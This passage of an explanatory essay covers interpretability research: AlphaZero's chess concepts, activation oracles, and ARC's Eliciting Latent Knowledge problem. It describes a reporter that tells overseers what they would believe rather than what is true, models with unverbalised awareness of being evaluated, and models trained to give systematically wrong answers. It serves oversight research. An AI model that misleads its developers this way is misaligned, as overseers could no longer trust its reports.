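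The link between this puzzle and the others for the same concept is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the position of one's own pieces, but many good chess plans fit that description. They warn that their explanations may not capture the whole concept and that the link between the examples isn't immediately clear. They could state the concept in arithmetic by printing *v* and the network's weights and saying that it applies wherever *v* scores the preferred continuation higher. Readers could then tell which positions belong together, but they wouldn't have an explanation in chess terms.

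AlphaZero's concepts are knowledge that nobody has yet stated in the language of chess. Schut and colleagues think that a really new concept may need a new word. If chess players agree on which new positions fit a concept, they could name it and teach the name along with the examples.

Work on a different chess program also suggests that strong play may depend on more than the concepts people have named. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that resembles a language model and plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack. Alternatively, they may contain the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, or have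 dropped whatever isn't needed for choosing the move.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Schut and colleagues had to interpret each direction themselves, but other researchers have trained language models to do this. In LatentQA, a method from 2024, a model receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The first such models had narrow tasks, such as answering questions about another model's instructions or describing what it had inferred about a user. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer any question about activations. Because an oracle answers in sentences, its answer can specify that the dog bit the man, while the J-lens can only list "dog", "man" and "bite".

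An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject model, the one whose activations researchers want to read. The researchers run the subject model on a text and save its activations at some layer. They then give the oracle a question preceded by empty slots, and fill each slot with the saved activations for one token of the text. The oracle therefore never receives the text itself. Training changes only a small set of added weights, so the oracle keeps most of the subject model's knowledge of language.

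*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three kinds of training data: questions and answers from LatentQA, yes/no classification tasks, and ordinary web text, for which the oracle has to predict the words before or after the activations it receives. The last task needs no labels, because the text contains the answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their oracles could uncover information hidden in a model. In one test, the oracle had to name a word that they had trained a model to hint at but never write. In another, the oracle had to detect that further training had made a model misaligned, meaning that it no longer behaved as its developers intended. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such specially trained models. These are good tests because the researchers know the answers, as Reber knew the grammar behind his strings of letters.

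A correct answer can still mislead, because the oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader would. Suppose the subject model has read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and a researcher asks the oracle which animal the model is thinking of. The oracle might reconstruct the sentence, infer that the animal is a spider, and answer "a spider" even if the subject model had never identified the animal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives this as one reason why oracles are hard to evaluate.

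To test whether an oracle is only recovering the text a model has read, a researcher could train two copies of a model to keep different secret words, such as "gold" and "ship", and give both the same neutral text. An oracle that could recover only the text would give the same answer for both copies. If it named the right word each time, it would have to be using information from the models themselves.

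Oracles also give made-up or vague answers, and researchers lack a good way to check whether an answer is faithful to the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes partial remedies, including better question-and-answer data, activations from several layers at once, text written by the subject model, and a stronger signal from the activations when they enter the oracle.

An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the subject model doesn't represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles with blind spots for particular concepts after further training. It distinguishes information present in the activations from information the oracle can put into words. A researcher who suspects a blind spot could fit a probe for the concept. If the probe succeeds where the oracle fails, the activations contain the information but the oracle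 can't express it. So the observer can also have tacit knowledge, or at least access to information that it doesn't state.

The wording of a question matters here, as it does when researchers question a model directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle that was asked whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment (real use). Oracles may favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers asked the question in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the logit for "evaluation" minus the logit for "deployment" is 0.2 when "deployment" comes last and 1.4 when "evaluation" does. The average, 0.8, favours "evaluation", and the word order shifts the result by 0.6 in either direction. An oracle might also lean towards "evaluation" whatever activations it receives. Averaging can't remove that bias, so researchers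 also need to compare the oracle's answers for activations from both settings.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

People can mark an oracle's answers only if they know the right ones. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, described the resulting problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a model has learned things that its developers don't know, and they train a reporter to read its activations and answer questions about what it has learned. They have to train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves, even though they need it for the others.

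The report's main example is a vault with a diamond in it and a camera pointed at the diamond. In a simplified version, the model's activations contain both whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the camera's picture shows a diamond. The developers ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, uses the activations to report whether the diamond is in the vault. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the screen would believe, which here depends only on whether the picture shows a diamond.

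| What happens at night | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only nights like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly. Even a million more such nights wouldn't distinguish them, because both would give the same answers. The developers might test the finished reporter on new nights and find that it is always right, yet it could still be the human simulator. It would mislead them on the night when they most need the information in the model.

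Adding nights with a photograph to the training data makes the problem worse if nobody notices the trick. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training nights have a photograph, and people label all ten "Yes". The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the human simulator. The soybean program had a milder form of this problem. If an expert had regularly mistaken one disease for another, the program would have learned rules that repeated his mistake.

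An oracle that reconstructs a text and answers as a reader would is close to a human simulator. It does well on questions whose answers a reader of the text would know, and those are the easiest questions for researchers to write.

The Alignment Research Center considered several ways to favour the direct translator and described how each might fail. Developers could give people better tools for noticing photographs, but a capable model may know about tricks that people miss even with those tools. They could prefer the simpler reporter, hoping that reading off a fact is simpler than imitating a person. That seems likely in the vault, where the model has a single number for the diamond. But if the model represents the world very differently from people, the translation could be complicated, and imitating a person might be simpler. Preferring the reporter that needs less computation has the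 same weakness. Developers could also check whether the answers to many questions are consistent, but a person fooled by a photograph can have perfectly consistent beliefs.

These objections describe what could happen, because the Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Other researchers would settle for one that works on the models people actually build. According to *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Collin Burns has argued that methods that find concepts without labels should also work on systems more capable than people, and so offer a practical approach to the problem. If nobody labels the nights, a reporter can't learn to repeat people's mistakes from the labels. But a search without labels may find some other property instead, such as what a person would believe, as critics said of Burns's own search for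 a direction for truth.

Experiments on trained models are somewhat encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could still recover most of the information about the right answers, even on questions harder than those used to fit the probes. The models therefore still represented the right answers while giving Bob's wrong ones. But the researchers had planted the mistakes and knew the right answer in every case, and a model that had learned to deceive people without being trained to might represent the truth differently.

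The Center itself later proposed a related method that doesn't require a translation. Its researchers would study how a model normally arrives at the prediction that the camera will show a diamond, and raise an alarm when it arrives at the same prediction in an unusual way. On most nights, the picture shows a diamond because there is one in the vault, but on the night of the photograph, something else in the model's activations would have to produce the prediction. The owner would learn from the alarm only that the usual explanation for the picture no longer held, not what had happened. The alarm could also go off for a harmless reason, such as a spider walking across the lens.
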